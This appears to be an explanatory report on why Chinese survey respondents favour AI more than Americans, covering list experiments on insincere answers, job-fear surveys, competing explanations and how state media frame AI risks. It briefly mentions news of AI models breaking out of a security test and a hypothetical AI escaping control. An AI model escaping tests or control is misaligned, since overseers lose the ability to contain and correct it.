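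Because the researcher assigned people at random, the harmless statements should apply equally often in both groups and contribute about 1.4 to each average. The remaining 0.7 in the second group's average comes from the fourth statement, so about 70% of that group trust the government. The direct question gave 90%, which suggests that about 20% of people claim a trust they do not feel. An answer of "two" does not reveal which two statements the person meant.

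This protection fails at the extremes. Answering "none" reveals that a person doesn't trust the government, so a frightened person might say "one" instead. Researchers therefore choose harmless statements that are unlikely to be all true or all false for the same person. The method also has a larger margin of error, which in this example would be about seven points either way, compared with about two for a direct question to 1,000 people.

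### What list experiments have found in China

Nicholson and Huang ran their survey between April and June 2018. They asked participants how many of four groups they trusted: neighbours, classmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police. They added the central government to the list for some participants and their local government for others. They used another list to measure support for ending the limit on presidential terms, which China had removed that March.

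The largest gaps come from two online surveys in June and November 2020, each with about 2,000 respondents and quotas based on the 2010 census. The smallest come from an earlier face-to-face survey by the political scientist Wenfang Tang. Nicholson and Huang compare its results with their own.

| Survey and question | Asked directly | Estimated from the list | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang, 2012–13: trust in central government | 92% | 88% | 4 |
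| Nicholson and Huang, 2018: trust in local government | 72.3% | 67% | 5.3 |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018: trust in central government | 90.4% | 76.7% | 13.7 |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018: ending the presidential term limit | 59.6% | about 37% | 22.6 |
| Online surveys, 2020: support for Xi Jinping | about 95% | 65–70% | nearly 30 |
| Online surveys, 2020: China's system of government is best | 85–89% | just over 50% | about 35 |

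Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, used four list experiments in an online survey and found gaps of 16 to 22 points. Nicholson and Huang cite a gap of 25 points from a later version of that work and one of 28 from another online study. In *Support for government in China*, a commentary on this research, Hickel reports the corresponding levels of support as 66% for confidence in the national government and 62% for trust in national leaders. Most of the estimates thus put support for the central government or its leaders above half but well below 90%.

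Researchers disagree about why the gaps vary so much. Unlike the online samples, Tang's was nationally representative. However, people in face-to-face interviews sometimes count the statements on their fingers, which lets the interviewer see which ones they accept. Some of Tang's harmless statements were also easy to check, which may have made respondents more cautious. Attitudes could also have changed in the five or more years between Tang's survey and the online ones.

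Researchers also disagree about whether the list estimates are themselves too high. Those who ran the 2020 surveys treat theirs as a maximum, because someone who fears online surveillance may not trust the list either. Nicholson and Huang are more inclined to think the remaining trust is real. Their respondents were willing to oppose ending the term limit when the list protected them, so it is hard to argue that they were too frightened to reveal distrust of the government. However, the margin of error on the term-limit result was wide enough to include a majority in favour of ending the limit.

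Huang, Intawan and Nicholson's *In Government We Trust* used a different method, an association test that measures how quickly people link the government with positive or negative words. It found that the Chinese public had automatic trust in government, but that this was unrelated to the trust people stated in surveys. The result supports the view that some trust is genuine, but it doesn't show that the stated level is accurate. Critics of the method argue that people who have learned to fear the state may also quickly link it with positive words.

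The gaps seem to come from social desirability bias as well as fear. Nicholson and Huang also measured self-monitoring, the degree to which people adjust their behaviour to impress others, and found that people who did this a lot overstated their trust in the central government more than others did. Robinson and Tannenberg found the most self-censorship among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents. Online panels tend to over-represent wealthy, urban and young people, so they may draw heavily on the groups that self-censor most.

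All of these experiments measured political support. No published list experiment appears to have measured what people in China think of AI or surveillance technology, so any estimate of preference falsification on AI has to be based on the political results, and is probably too high. In the 2018 survey, the gap grew from 5 points for local government to 14 for the central government and 23 for Xi's freedom to stay in office, and most questions about AI concern the leadership less directly than any of these. Another list experiment, in Beijing, found that people censored themselves mainly on fundamental political issues and were franker about economic ones.

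### How wrong would the surveys have to be?

The table below gives a rough estimate of how large the errors would have to be to erase the contrast with the United States. It keeps Ipsos's American figure at 38% and applies different errors to the Chinese figure of 85%.

| Assumption | Adults whom the panel speaks for | Of these, share who truly agree | Share of other adults who agree | Result for China |
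|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 100% | 85% | – | 85% |
| Poor coverage only | 45% | 85% | 0% | 38% |
| Falsification only | 100% | 38% | – | 38% |
| Moderate versions of both | 60% | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Both, with hardly any support elsewhere | 60% | 60% | 5% | 38% |

Poor coverage could account for the whole gap only if the panel represented less than about 45% of adults and none of the rest agreed. That is very unlikely, because about four-fifths of the population is online and more than half use generative AI. If the panel represented 80% of adults, the Chinese figure would be 68% even if nobody else agreed.

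Falsification alone would have to account for 47 of the 85 points, so more than half of the people who agreed would have been insincere. No gap in the political experiments was that large, even on support for Xi Jinping.

A combination of errors is more plausible. Suppose the panel represents 60% of adults, and its results overstate agreement by 25 points, so that only 60% of this group truly agree. Suppose also that 40% of the remaining adults agree. Overall agreement would then be 52%, with 36 points from the first group (60% of 60%) and 16 from the second (40% of 40%). China would still be ahead of the United States, but by 14 points instead of 47. For China's total to fall to the US figure of 38%, agreement among the adults the panel doesn't represent would have to be only 5%.

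China's lead shrinks if the calculation starts from the Melbourne study, where 69% of Chinese respondents and a reported 35% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks. The same moderate errors would reduce the Chinese figure to about 42%, which is still above the American one. A 25-point correction is harsh for a question about a consumer technology, but somewhat harsher assumptions would close the gap.

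### Why figures on job fears disagree

A 2026 survey attributed to University College London reportedly found that fewer than 10% of Chinese respondents were worried about their job prospects. In the Ipsos survey of the same year, 52% of employed respondents thought AI was likely to replace their job. S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026) reported that about half of online adults in China agreed that AI might replace their jobs.

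These results can all be accurate, because the surveys asked different questions. Saying that something is likely is a stronger claim than saying it might happen. Worry is a feeling, and it depends on what a person thinks would follow. An accountant who plans to retire in three years may expect AI to take over the job and not mind. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of mostly Western surveys, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) also distinguish what people think about AI from how they feel about it, and say that neither translates directly into how they act.

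In King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds*, 69% of workers were worried about the economic impact of AI job losses, but more than half were not worried about their own job. A journalist could therefore cite the same survey to describe British workers as either alarmed or calm.

The format of a question can have a similar effect. If respondents must pick one main concern from a list, each concern gets a small share, even when most people would report several. The figure of under 10% may come from such a question, or it may describe a group of professionals with unusually secure jobs. Without the exact question and a description of the sample, the figure is poor evidence that Chinese people are relaxed about work.

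S&P Global also found that Americans were about as likely as Chinese respondents to agree that AI might replace their jobs, which is a further reason to doubt the twofold gap in the 2026 Ipsos survey. There is much stronger evidence that many people in China see a real threat to their jobs, because several surveys with different wording found this.

### What can be concluded about optimism

People in China are very probably more favourable to AI than Americans are. Surveys by different organisations, some with a neutral option and some without, all show this, and only several large errors in the same direction would reverse it. The size of the difference is much less certain. The true share of Chinese adults who see more good than harm in AI could be 80% or little more than half. China's exact rank among emerging economies is also uncertain, because survey panels in countries such as India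 and Indonesia have similar weaknesses.

Even an accurate figure of 85% would not show what people meant by their answer. People may agree that AI has more benefits than drawbacks because they enjoy using it, because they expect the country to gain even if their own trade suffers, or because they see no point in resisting. Qian (2026), in *Boarding China's Last Bus*, argues that what outsiders call enthusiasm is often a response that Chinese society learned from earlier upheavals, when adapting seemed the only choice allowed. A worker who spends the evenings learning to use AI agents because they fear losing their job could truthfully tell Ipsos that AI is useful and exciting, and also that it is likely to replace them.

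## Why Chinese respondents are more favourable than Western ones

Ipsos found that approval of AI was 47 points higher in China than in the United States in 2026. Any explanation of that gap also has to account for why so many Chinese workers expect AI to take their jobs.

Xinhua suggests that the causes are practical benefits in everyday life, stronger legal safeguards and a society used to rapid change. Foreign journalists and researchers also point to state propaganda, national pride, culture and the kinds of work people do. Hardly anyone has tested these causes against one another, so most of the evidence is indirect. If a cause is real, some groups or countries should be more favourable than others, and surveys sometimes show whether they are.

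### Growth and useful technology

In much of China, new technology and higher incomes arrived together, so people who saw earlier inventions improve their lives have good reason to expect the same of AI. Zilan Qian notes in the magazine Asterisk that the country had no high-speed railway in 2003 and 50,000 kilometres of it in 2025, while the whole European Union had 8,500 kilometres in 2023. Shoppers, including people who had never held a bank card, moved straight from cash to phone payments. According to ChinaTalk, broadband covers 98% of China's severely impoverished villages, and people are slow to question the downsides of new technology because the benefits have been so obvious.

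Different experiences of technology over the past 20 years may help explain why Chinese respondents are more favourable than American ones. *斯坦福调查显示：84%中国受访者对AI感到兴奋，美国比例仅为38%* (2026), an article on the Phoenix news portal (凤凰网), relays a Bloomberg account that includes this contrast. Chinese consumers gained online shopping, fast delivery and services in remote areas, while Americans have increasingly argued about social media's effect on teenagers, false information, privacy and the power of technology companies.

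If this explanation is right, the people who gained most from growth should be the keenest on AI. Edelman found that the richest quarter of Chinese respondents were much less likely than the poorest to expect AI to leave them behind, which fits, but the same was true in the United States. Older people, who remember life before the boom, should also be more favourable than those who grew up as growth slowed, but Edelman found almost no difference in trust between age groups in China. Parents may have passed their outlook on to their children, in which case comparing age groups is a weak test of the explanation.

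Wei (2026), in *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?*, attributes the gap among young people to different economic outlooks and job prospects. In the 2025 Harvard Youth Poll, 59% of Americans aged 18 to 29 believed that AI threatened their job prospects. But the prospects of young Chinese people are not obviously better. Qian puts youth unemployment in China at close to 17%. In a September 2025 Tencent Research Institute survey of more than 3,000 internet users, cited by ChinaTalk, nearly 80% worried that AI would devalue their professional skills, and younger respondents were more anxious about work than older ones.

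Wei also cites a Chinese survey of more than 7,000 people in which concern about AI taking jobs fell from an earlier 61% to 39% in 2025. The most common worry, at 46%, was that overusing AI would weaken people's own abilities. Ipsos found that the expectation of replacement rose over roughly the same period, so the trend in worry about jobs is unclear.

Usefulness in daily life is the most intuitive explanation, but finding AI useful is not enough to make people welcome it. In Citi's data, the heaviest users trusted AI's output more than lighter users did, though people who already like AI probably use it more. A bigger problem for this explanation is that Americans remained wary even as more of them used AI and many found it useful. In a SurveyMonkey poll from the second quarter of 2026, 38% of Americans used AI at least weekly, up from 30% a year earlier. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global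 attitudes toward AI* reports that 49% of American workers said AI had saved them time at work.

Government policy may strengthen both hopes and fears about AI. Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, told Fortune (2026) that China's government is so keen to spread AI across the economy that the technology may reach many fields sooner there than in other countries. Faster adoption gives people more uses for AI, but also more reason to think it could do their job.

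### More physical jobs

ChinaTalk estimates that 72% of Chinese workers have jobs that require physical presence, such as farming, construction or meal delivery, compared with 47% in the United States. Today's AI mainly threatens desk work, so a smaller share of Chinese workers has an immediate reason to fear it.

ChinaTalk's estimates of the blue-collar share of the workforce are rough. For China, ChinaTalk added the 22% of workers in agriculture to an outside estimate that 53% are blue-collar, and arrived at a range of 70% to 75%. For the United States, it added up official categories such as service, construction and transport jobs, and shop-floor staff, and arrived at 45% to 50%.

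Even if the estimate is right, the difference in the share of physical workers is too small to explain the gap in approval. If every physical worker in both countries approved of AI and no desk worker did, approval would be 72% in China and 47% in the United States. Even this extreme assumption produces a gap of only 25 points, about half of what Ipsos found. Online panels also include too few manual workers, so the explanation does not apply to many of the people who answered favourably.

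If the explanation is right, Chinese workers should also be less afraid than Americans of being replaced by AI. Only Ipsos's odd American result for 2024 fits that prediction, but Ipsos's 2026 survey and S&P Global's survey do not.

### What factory workers think of automation

The best direct evidence on Chinese manual workers comes from *Little to Lose* (Wu and Sun, 2025), a study in the journal China Quarterly. Wu and Sun surveyed 2,445 production workers and more than 600 companies in 19 cities in Guangdong, a southern province that produces about a quarter of China's exports. They also interviewed managers and workers from 76 companies and visited 34 factories. They did this work just before the Covid-19 pandemic, so the machines they studied were industrial robots and driverless forklifts rather than generative AI.

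Wu and Sun expected to hear about wages and unemployment, but workers rarely mentioned either unless asked. They talked about safer and lighter work. Some also appreciated the climate control that certain machines need, which makes Guangdong's humid summers easier to bear. Among workers who had experienced automation, 63% said it had made their job less strenuous and 5% said it had made it more strenuous. Pay had risen for 28% and fallen for 7%. Only 2% of the workers surveyed had lost their job or moved to another post because of new technology in the previous two years.

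Of these workers, 47% thought their job could be automated within five to ten years, but they were calm, partly because other jobs were plentiful. Nearly 90% of the companies reported labour shortages, and one state-owned maker of car electronics lost more than half its production workers every year.

Local workers were more worried about automation than migrants from elsewhere in China, although locals had better legal protection. This is partly because of household registration (户口, hukou), which ties many public services to a registered place of residence that people inherit from their parents. Most migrants cannot send their children to state schools in the city where they work, and they are less likely than locals to have a formal contract. They therefore had little to lose, and many said they could sell insurance, drive for a ride-hailing company or deliver food instead. Many also had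 land at home to fall back on. Local workers had better jobs, so they found fewer of these alternatives acceptable.

Local workers also cost their employers more. In Shenzhen, a company had to pay 6% of a local worker's salary towards medical insurance, but could pay 0.5% or less for a migrant. Rules meant to protect local workers may therefore give companies a reason to replace them first.

To test this account, Wu and Sun asked workers how worried they would be about losing their job if their company automated, and how easily they could find another with similar pay. Migrants were less worried and more confident of finding another job. After controlling for age, education, industry and other factors, Wu and Sun estimated that this confidence accounted for about 30% of the effect of migrant status on worry. The total effect of migrant status was modest, about as large as the effect of completing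 one more stage of education.

The sample was not representative, and it left out people who had already lost factory work to automation. A government bureau distributed the questionnaires, although Wu and Sun argue that the bureau had more reason to exaggerate the harm than to hide it.

Wu and Sun suggest that the same reasoning may apply across countries. An American factory worker with a well-paid union job would struggle to find another as good, whereas a migrant worker in Guangdong might find a similar job within weeks. It also predicts that educated young people in China should be anxious, because they have trained for office jobs that are hard to get, and the Tencent survey found that they are. But the reasoning explains who in China is afraid better than it explains why the country as a whole is so favourable.

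### Confidence that the state will restrain companies

Many Americans doubt that their government can control large technology companies. If people in China believe that theirs can, they have less reason to fear what those companies build. Bloomberg's account treats this as one of two main differences between the countries. The other is whether people expect to benefit from AI. In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), the journalist Lily Kuo imagines that Beijing could respond to an AI that had escaped control by shutting it down, imposing an internet blackout and rounding up those responsible.

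The comparative figures fit this explanation. 凤凰网 quotes Stanford data showing that 81% of people in Singapore, 76% in Indonesia and 73% in Malaysia trust their government to regulate AI, compared with 31% in the United States. The article gives no figure for China. The closest evidence is the Melbourne finding that most Chinese respondents thought existing safeguards sufficient, though preference falsification may inflate that result. Favourable views of AI may also lead to confidence in the rules, because people who think AI is harmless will tend to think the rules are good enough.

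The Chinese government is urging companies to adopt AI, so trusting the state does little to ease people's worries about work. This may be one reason people in China can be confident about regulation and still expect to lose their jobs.

### Favourable coverage and national pride

State media mostly present AI as a source of growth, and censors can remove alarming stories. People who hear mainly about AI's benefits are likely to think of those first when a pollster asks about it. Bob Chen, a venture capital investor, told ChinaTalk that China has convinced its people to see AI as a point of pride, which ChinaTalk attributes partly to effective propaganda. But no published survey appears to show that people who follow more state media are more favourable to AI.

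Chinese pride in AI has roots in earlier history. Chinese schools teach that the last imperial dynasty shut out the world, missed the industrial revolution and suffered defeat by European powers and Japan. A familiar slogan sums up the lesson as "those who fall behind get beaten" (落后就要挨打). People who learned this history may see a successful Chinese AI model as proof that the country has caught up.

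In Ipsos's surveys, Chinese approval of AI has barely changed since 2024, even though the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that rivalled the best American ones. This suggests that pride does not have a large effect, although approval was already so high that it had little room to rise. China stands out most for its confidence in what AI will do for the national economy, which is better evidence for pride, but propaganda about growth would produce the same result.

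### Stories about machines

Cultural explanations start from stories, which in the West often involve an apocalypse or a creation that turns on its maker. Kuo, writing in The Straits Times, contrasts this with a Chinese view of AI as part of nature rather than a destructive force. Few of the elite students Corvino and Li surveyed saw AI as a threat to human existence, which is consistent with Kuo's account. But Ipsos asked about everyday products, so culture could affect views of catastrophic risk without explaining much of the gap Ipsos measured.

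A simpler version of this idea is that people in the two countries think of different things when they hear "AI". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, has described China as "AI-pilled, but not AGI-pilled". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can match people at most kinds of mental work. American technology companies often talk about it, while Chinese policy concentrates on putting AI into factories, schools and hospitals. Americans answering a survey about AI may therefore be more likely than Chinese respondents to picture a potential rival to humanity rather than a useful machine.

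### Qian's opposing argument: enthusiasm as adaptation

Frightened people can look optimistic because they are in the habit of adapting, a habit Qian traces to the state-sector layoffs of the 1990s. In 1997 the government decided to consolidate its strategic enterprises and let the rest restructure, merge or collapse. Its slogan was "reduce headcount, increase efficiency" (减员增效). By the end of 1999 more than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs. The north-east suffered most. In Tiexi, a district of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers were out of a job by the end of the decade.

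These workers lost more than a wage, because the work unit (单位, danwei) had also provided housing, medical care, childcare and pensions, and colleagues were also neighbours. The government set up retraining centres, tax breaks and a minimum income scheme, but the money was often too little or never arrived. In one case, an official embezzled the subsidies of 556 laid-off workers. Foreign companies were hiring, but they wanted graduates or young migrants rather than people in their forties and fifties with industrial skills.

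Meanwhile the economy of the Pearl River Delta, the manufacturing region around Guangzhou and Shenzhen, grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001. Because some people were getting rich while others lost everything, many came to believe that those who lost out were lazy or unskilled. Officials described the changes as historically inevitable. Workers could not stop or steer the reforms, so they came to see adapting quickly as the only permissible response.

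The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the result a "last bus" mentality, the fear that anyone who misses the current opportunity will be left out for good. This mentality began in the north-east, but Qian thinks it has since spread across regions and classes. Around 2000 the opportunity was learning English, and in the late 2010s it was learning to code. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses, and in 2026 people queued to install OpenClaw, an AI agent.

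Someone with this outlook could truthfully tell a pollster that AI has more benefits than drawbacks. Many people thought the same of English, whether or not they ever needed it. Phone payments are convenient but also close to compulsory, because a person without them cannot pay in most shops. Qian accepts that some of the enthusiasm is genuine, particularly among people who did well in the 1990s, but the usual survey questions cannot distinguish liking AI from believing that it is inevitable. The economist Nie Huihua has compared the 1998 reforms to life-saving surgery, and respondents may see AI the same way, as good for the country but painful for themselves.

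Several findings support Qian. In Citi's survey, the people who used AI most were also the most likely to expect job losses. Selena Guo of the advisory firm China Policy described something close to the last-bus mentality when she told ChinaTalk that most people are afraid of missing out and think that if they don't learn a new tool, an employer will hire someone who has.

Research on welfare gives more mixed support. Fan, Ning and He (2022), in *How Does Automation Risk Shape Social Policy Preference?*, used a nationally representative survey to compare Chinese workers whose jobs were at higher and lower risk of automation. Unlike in some European studies, those at greater risk were no more likely to want the government to redistribute income, perhaps because they expected no help. But they were much more likely to want the state to take responsibility for supporting the elderly, so they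 had not given up on it altogether. Fan and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that most redistributive benefits in China do not depend on having a job, so the threat of losing one gives workers little extra reason to want them.

Other findings are harder for Qian to explain. Ipsos asks separately about excitement and nervousness, and in 2026 twice as many Chinese respondents were excited as were nervous. If fear drove much of the approval, more people should admit to being nervous, unless they hide it or regard the fear as normal. No one has shown that the layoffs caused the attitude, either. The cheerful factory workers in Wu and Sun's survey don't count against the argument, because they were in Guangdong, which contains the region that gained most in the 1990s. A similar survey in Shenyang would be a much better test.

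### Comparing other countries

If a cause explains the enthusiasm in China, it should generally be present in other enthusiastic countries and absent from wary ones.

| Explanation | What it predicts elsewhere | What surveys show |
|---|---|---|
| Growth alongside new technology | Enthusiasm where living standards rose fast within living memory | Fits India, Indonesia, South Korea and, in reverse, Japan |
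| Trust in regulators | More enthusiasm where people trust the government to control AI | Fits Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and the United States |
| Media that stress benefits | Less enthusiasm in countries without such control of the media | Does not fit India, Indonesia or Thailand |
| More physical jobs | Less fear of replacement where manual work is common | Does not fit Indonesia or Thailand |
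| Pride in national AI success | Less enthusiasm in countries without leading AI companies | Does not fit Indonesia or Thailand |
| Cultural views of machines | Similar attitudes across East Asia | Japan is calm about AI, but much less excited than China |
| The layoffs of the 1990s | A mixture of approval and job fear found mainly in China | Thais and Indonesians show the same mixture |

Indonesia is the most useful comparison because it has competitive elections, a largely private press and a Muslim majority, yet its people are about as favourable to AI as people in China. Neither Chinese media control nor Chinese philosophy is therefore necessary for this level of enthusiasm, though both may still contribute to it in China. A broader version of Qian's argument, about people who have learned to cope with upheaval without much help from the state, could still hold, since Indonesia and Thailand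 suffered badly in the Asian financial crisis of 1997.

Favourable coverage may do more to reduce worry than to create excitement. Indians and Thais are almost as excited about AI as people in China, but much more nervous. But Japanese people are even less nervous than Chinese people, and Japan doesn't have Chinese-style censorship. Japan has a shortage of workers and has had decades of slow growth, which may explain why people there have few strong hopes or fears about AI.

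In a Pew Research Center survey of more than 50,000 people in 37 countries, fear of job losses and trust in AI also varied sharply with national income, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). The cause may not be income itself, because poorer countries also tend to have younger populations, faster growth and more physical work. South Korea and Singapore became rich within living memory, so recent growth explains their enthusiasm for AI better than present income does.

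Ipsos suggests that countries that want to change their position in the world welcome AI, while those that want to protect their position are wary of it. This fits the enthusiasm in China, India and Indonesia and the wariness in much of the West. It also resembles Wu and Sun's finding that workers in Guangdong with more to lose were more worried. But nobody has measured these national ambitions separately, so it is easy to decide what a country wants after seeing how its people answered.

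The gap also partly reflects Western pessimism. Ipsos finds that people in Canada, Australia and Britain, like Americans, are more nervous and less excited about AI. These countries share a language and much of their news, so alarm may spread easily between them. If so, media coverage could account for more of the pessimism in the United States than of the optimism in China.

Recent growth alongside useful technology is the best-supported explanation, because it fits the widest range of countries and has an obvious mechanism. Trust in regulators also has good support across countries, although the Chinese evidence is weaker. Favourable coverage and national pride plausibly contribute too, especially to China's unusual confidence about its economy. Physical work explains little of the difference in approval. Cultural beliefs may plausibly influence fear of catastrophe, but there is little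 evidence that they explain attitudes to everyday products. Qian warns convincingly about what favourable answers may mean, but the role of the 1990s layoffs remains untested.

### Data that would separate the explanations

A survey that followed the same people for several years could show whether they come to like AI after using it or use it because they already like it. Researchers could test the effect of the media by comparing similar people who follow different news sources, or by showing randomly chosen respondents a critical article before they answer. They could also compare respondents in China with Chinese people living abroad, many of whom keep their cultural background but read different news. A list experiment on trust in AI regulation would show how much of that trust is sincere.

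Testing Qian's argument requires comparing the north-east with the Pearl River Delta and asking respondents whether anyone in their family lost a state job in the 1990s. Pollsters should also ask whether respondents would use AI less if everyone else did too, which surveys seldom include. An office worker who enjoys AI would say no, but one who uses it mainly to keep up with colleagues might be relieved to stop.

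## How state media present the dangers of AI

Favourable coverage may contribute to Chinese optimism about AI, but state media also report its dangers. In August 2026, People's Daily ran articles on AI models that broke out of a security test, on jobs that AI would eliminate and on children who copy its answers. In each case the writer soon turned to a remedy, such as new rules, retraining or better teaching.

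### How a line spreads

The party often introduces a new position on AI in a speech. On 8 July 2026, Xi Jinping told a gathering of scientists that AI's "double-edged sword" effect was becoming more obvious, and called for technology that is safe, controllable and good for the people. Eight days later, the website of Qiushi, the party's leading theoretical journal, published *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always remain a human tool"; Wen, 2026), which ends by quoting this passage from the speech. The newsletter Sinocism, which published an English translation, identifies Wen as a pen name used for commentaries, so the essay probably represents the journal's view rather than one writer's.

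Other outlets repeat Xi's phrases. On 20 July Southcn, a Guangdong news site, republished China News Service's *谈人工智能，习近平用了一句中国古语* (2026), a column about an old Chinese saying Xi had used when discussing AI. At the 2026 World AI Conference, Xi called for stronger awareness of risk and for AI that is "safe and controllable". People's Daily's *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026), an essay published on 1 December, includes these words in its opening lines.

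Commentators then apply the leadership's language to the news. In *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* ("Harnessing the thousand-mile horse of AI"), a People's Daily column of 6 August, Meng (2026) used an accident at OpenAI to argue for stronger rules. Xinhua's website had posted the column by 7.23 that morning and Zhejiang province's official news site by 8.44, and Southcn carried it the same day. Republishing costs a provincial site almost nothing and is politically safe, so a column can reach many people who don't read People's Daily.

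Whole sentences also recur. In June 2026 Yang Jianlei wrote in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a feature in another party journal, Hongqi Wengao, that AI remains an extension of human labour and intelligence, however ingenious the algorithms and however large the computing clusters. Wen's July essay contains almost the same sentence. Wen also recommends meeting the uncertainty of technology with the certainty of institutions, and three weeks later Meng recommended meeting it with the certainty of rules. The writers may have borrowed from one another or from a common official text.

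Policy announcements also prompt commentary. On 27 January 2026 the human resources ministry promised a document on AI and employment, and People's Daily's economic desk responded with a column about whether people's jobs were safe. Sheehan notes that officials and experts also use such commentaries to try out and discuss possible policies.

### An opportunity that rules can keep safe

Yang presents AI mainly as a national opportunity. He lists China's advantages as plentiful electricity, a complete range of industries, millions of factories in which to test AI, huge amounts of data and a state that can concentrate resources. He also admits weaknesses, including dependence on foreign chips and a habit of improving other people's inventions. He considers both "panic" about machines replacing humans and blind faith in algorithms to be misconceptions that could lead to strategic mistakes.

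The word "controllable" (可控) has more than one meaning in these articles. When Yang calls for a "self-reliant and controllable" path, he mostly means that foreign governments should not be able to cut off China's chips and software. Meng uses the word for AI that stays under human control. A reader who sees "safe and controllable AI" in a headline cannot tell from the phrase alone whether the danger is an American export ban or AI that escapes human control.

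State media usually propose regulation, whatever the danger. Meng cites rules on labelling AI-generated content and a compulsory national standard for the security of AI agents, and argues that good safety management gives companies room to experiment. Wen asks for clearer laws, ethical review at every stage of a product's life, penalties for companies that misuse AI, and better public understanding of algorithms.

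Wen's essay is one of the harsher pieces in the party press. Wen warns that if AI decides who gets information, resources and opportunities, and ordinary people cannot understand or challenge those decisions, society will become a giant testing ground for algorithms. Wen blames this danger on companies and on a Western habit of valuing efficiency above all else. Wen does not discuss the government's own use of AI, although the elite students in Corvino and Li's survey ranked surveillance first more often than any other danger.

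### Misuse and bad habits

Everyday harms are easier for state media to cover, because they usually have an identifiable victim and someone to correct. In March 2026, well-known voice actors protested that companies were copying their voices without permission. ChinaTalk reports that state media then described AI voice cloning as a legal grey area, implying that the law needed updating. Wen's essay also raises the problem of AI-generated text, pictures and video that can pass for genuine.

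Some of these harms come from ordinary use. On 28 August, People's Daily (2026) discussed parents' and teachers' worries that children who copy AI's answers will become lazy thinkers, and that those who rely on devices will find it harder to get on with others. The writer proposed using AI to free teachers' time without replacing them, and giving more weight to curiosity and critical thinking. One school attached to Tsinghua University, for example, was trying out AI assistants that marked homework while teachers concentrated on individual pupils.

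### Jobs lost, jobs created

State media regularly accept that AI will eliminate some jobs, but they almost always add that it will create others. In *人工智能蓬勃发展，会提供哪些就业机会*, published on 25 August 2026, People's Daily answered a reader's question by citing a World Economic Forum forecast that AI and other factors would eliminate 92 million jobs worldwide by 2030 and create 170 million. It added that more than 30 of the 110 occupations China had officially recognised since 2019 were closely linked to AI. One of them is AI trainer, for which over 10,000 people in Shanghai took skills assessments in 2025.

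*以系统治理应对AI就业影响*, an early 2026 commentary by Li on Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of the party tabloid Global Times, also cites the World Economic Forum's figures. The figures are weak evidence about AI because the forecast includes other causes of change. A count of new occupations is even weaker evidence, because a job title may cover a million people or a few hundred.

*把握产业变革下的三重就业机遇* (2026), a People's Daily article that Huanqiu carried in late March, reports 3.5 vacancies for every qualified technical worker in AI and 5.2 in robotics. These ratios show a shortage of engineers, which is little help to someone such as a translator who has just lost a job.

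### Alarm from abroad

Another common argument is that Americans exaggerate the dangers. In *渲染AI带来的就业焦虑,大可不必* ("There is no need to play up AI job anxiety"), published on Huanqiu, apparently in October 2025, Wang responded to a US Senate committee report warning that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. Wang thought that much of this sort of news blamed AI for normal changes in an industry or presented guesses as facts, and that some people made shocking predictions to attract clicks.

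The fullest example is *AI冲击就业?* (2026), which the People's Daily economic desk published in early March. It replies to a scenario by the American firm Citrini Research, in which AI agents replace office workers at almost no cost. Laid-off workers spend less, so companies cut costs by replacing more workers. By June 2028, American unemployment has passed 10.2% and the stock market has fallen 38% from its peak. The scenario spread widely online, and People's Daily blamed it for a fall in American technology shares.

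The economic desk's main objection was that the scenario treats the economy as static. It made four arguments:

- If people cannot afford to buy anything, companies lose sales and stop investing in AI, which slows the replacement of workers.
- As wages fall, human workers become cheaper than AI for some tasks.
- AI creates new industries and new demand for services.
- Governments can respond with unemployment insurance, retraining, taxes and transfers.

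The first two arguments are less reassuring than they seem. In the first, the mechanism that limits the damage works only after many people have lost their income. The second saves jobs by cutting pay, so an accountant might keep her job but lose half her salary. The other two arguments are stronger, but they depend on how quickly new jobs appear and how generous the government is. The economic desk accepted that the scenario was useful as a warning but accused Citrini of magnifying existing anxiety.

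American companies' safety warnings have also drawn criticism. Anthropic at first gave only selected institutions access to its Mythos model, citing safety. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an English-language commentary by Dong on a Tsinghua University research centre's website, called this partly "a claim to the moral high ground" and objected that judgements about which systems are dangerous rely mostly on American standards for American products. This objection concerns who should judge AI's safety, and is compatible with believing that the danger is real.

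### Making anxiety controllable

In early 2026 Science and Technology Daily published a commentary headlined, in Sheehan's translation, "AI Must be Controllable, and Technological Anxiety Must Also be Controllable". It responded to the craze for OpenClaw, the AI agent that people had queued to install. The commentary said the craze had little to do with the software and called OpenClaw an "emotional amplifier" for a widespread fear of falling behind.

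The commentary urges technology companies not to exaggerate what their products can do or ignore security risks, and online platforms to stop promoting the message that people who don't use AI will fall behind. It makes no demands of anxious people themselves. Its recommendations would protect people from sellers of AI courses, who profit from their customers' fear.

The headline also uses the same adjective for machines and people's feelings. The commentary argues that society's mood needs a buffer because technology is moving so fast. This makes anxiety something for the authorities and platforms to manage, whether or not it is justified. Platforms that already delete too much to stay out of trouble might remove a worker's honest account of losing a job to AI along with the advertisements. However, the commentary was not an order, and Sheehan does not report that any platform acted on it.

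### The "rice bowls" commentary

In March 2026 a People's Daily commentary argued that AI was not stealing people's "rice bowls", a common Chinese metaphor for livelihoods. Sheehan reports that it tried to calm readers and focused on education. One paragraph listed education proposals from the new five-year plan, especially lifelong learning, and described them as a safety net for workers.

Sheehan objects that nothing in this safety net gives people money. A 50-year-old who loses an office job might benefit from a course in using AI agents, but would still have to pay rent while taking it. Sheehan also notes that Xi opposes "welfarism", his word for an overgenerous welfare state, because he thinks it makes people lazy.

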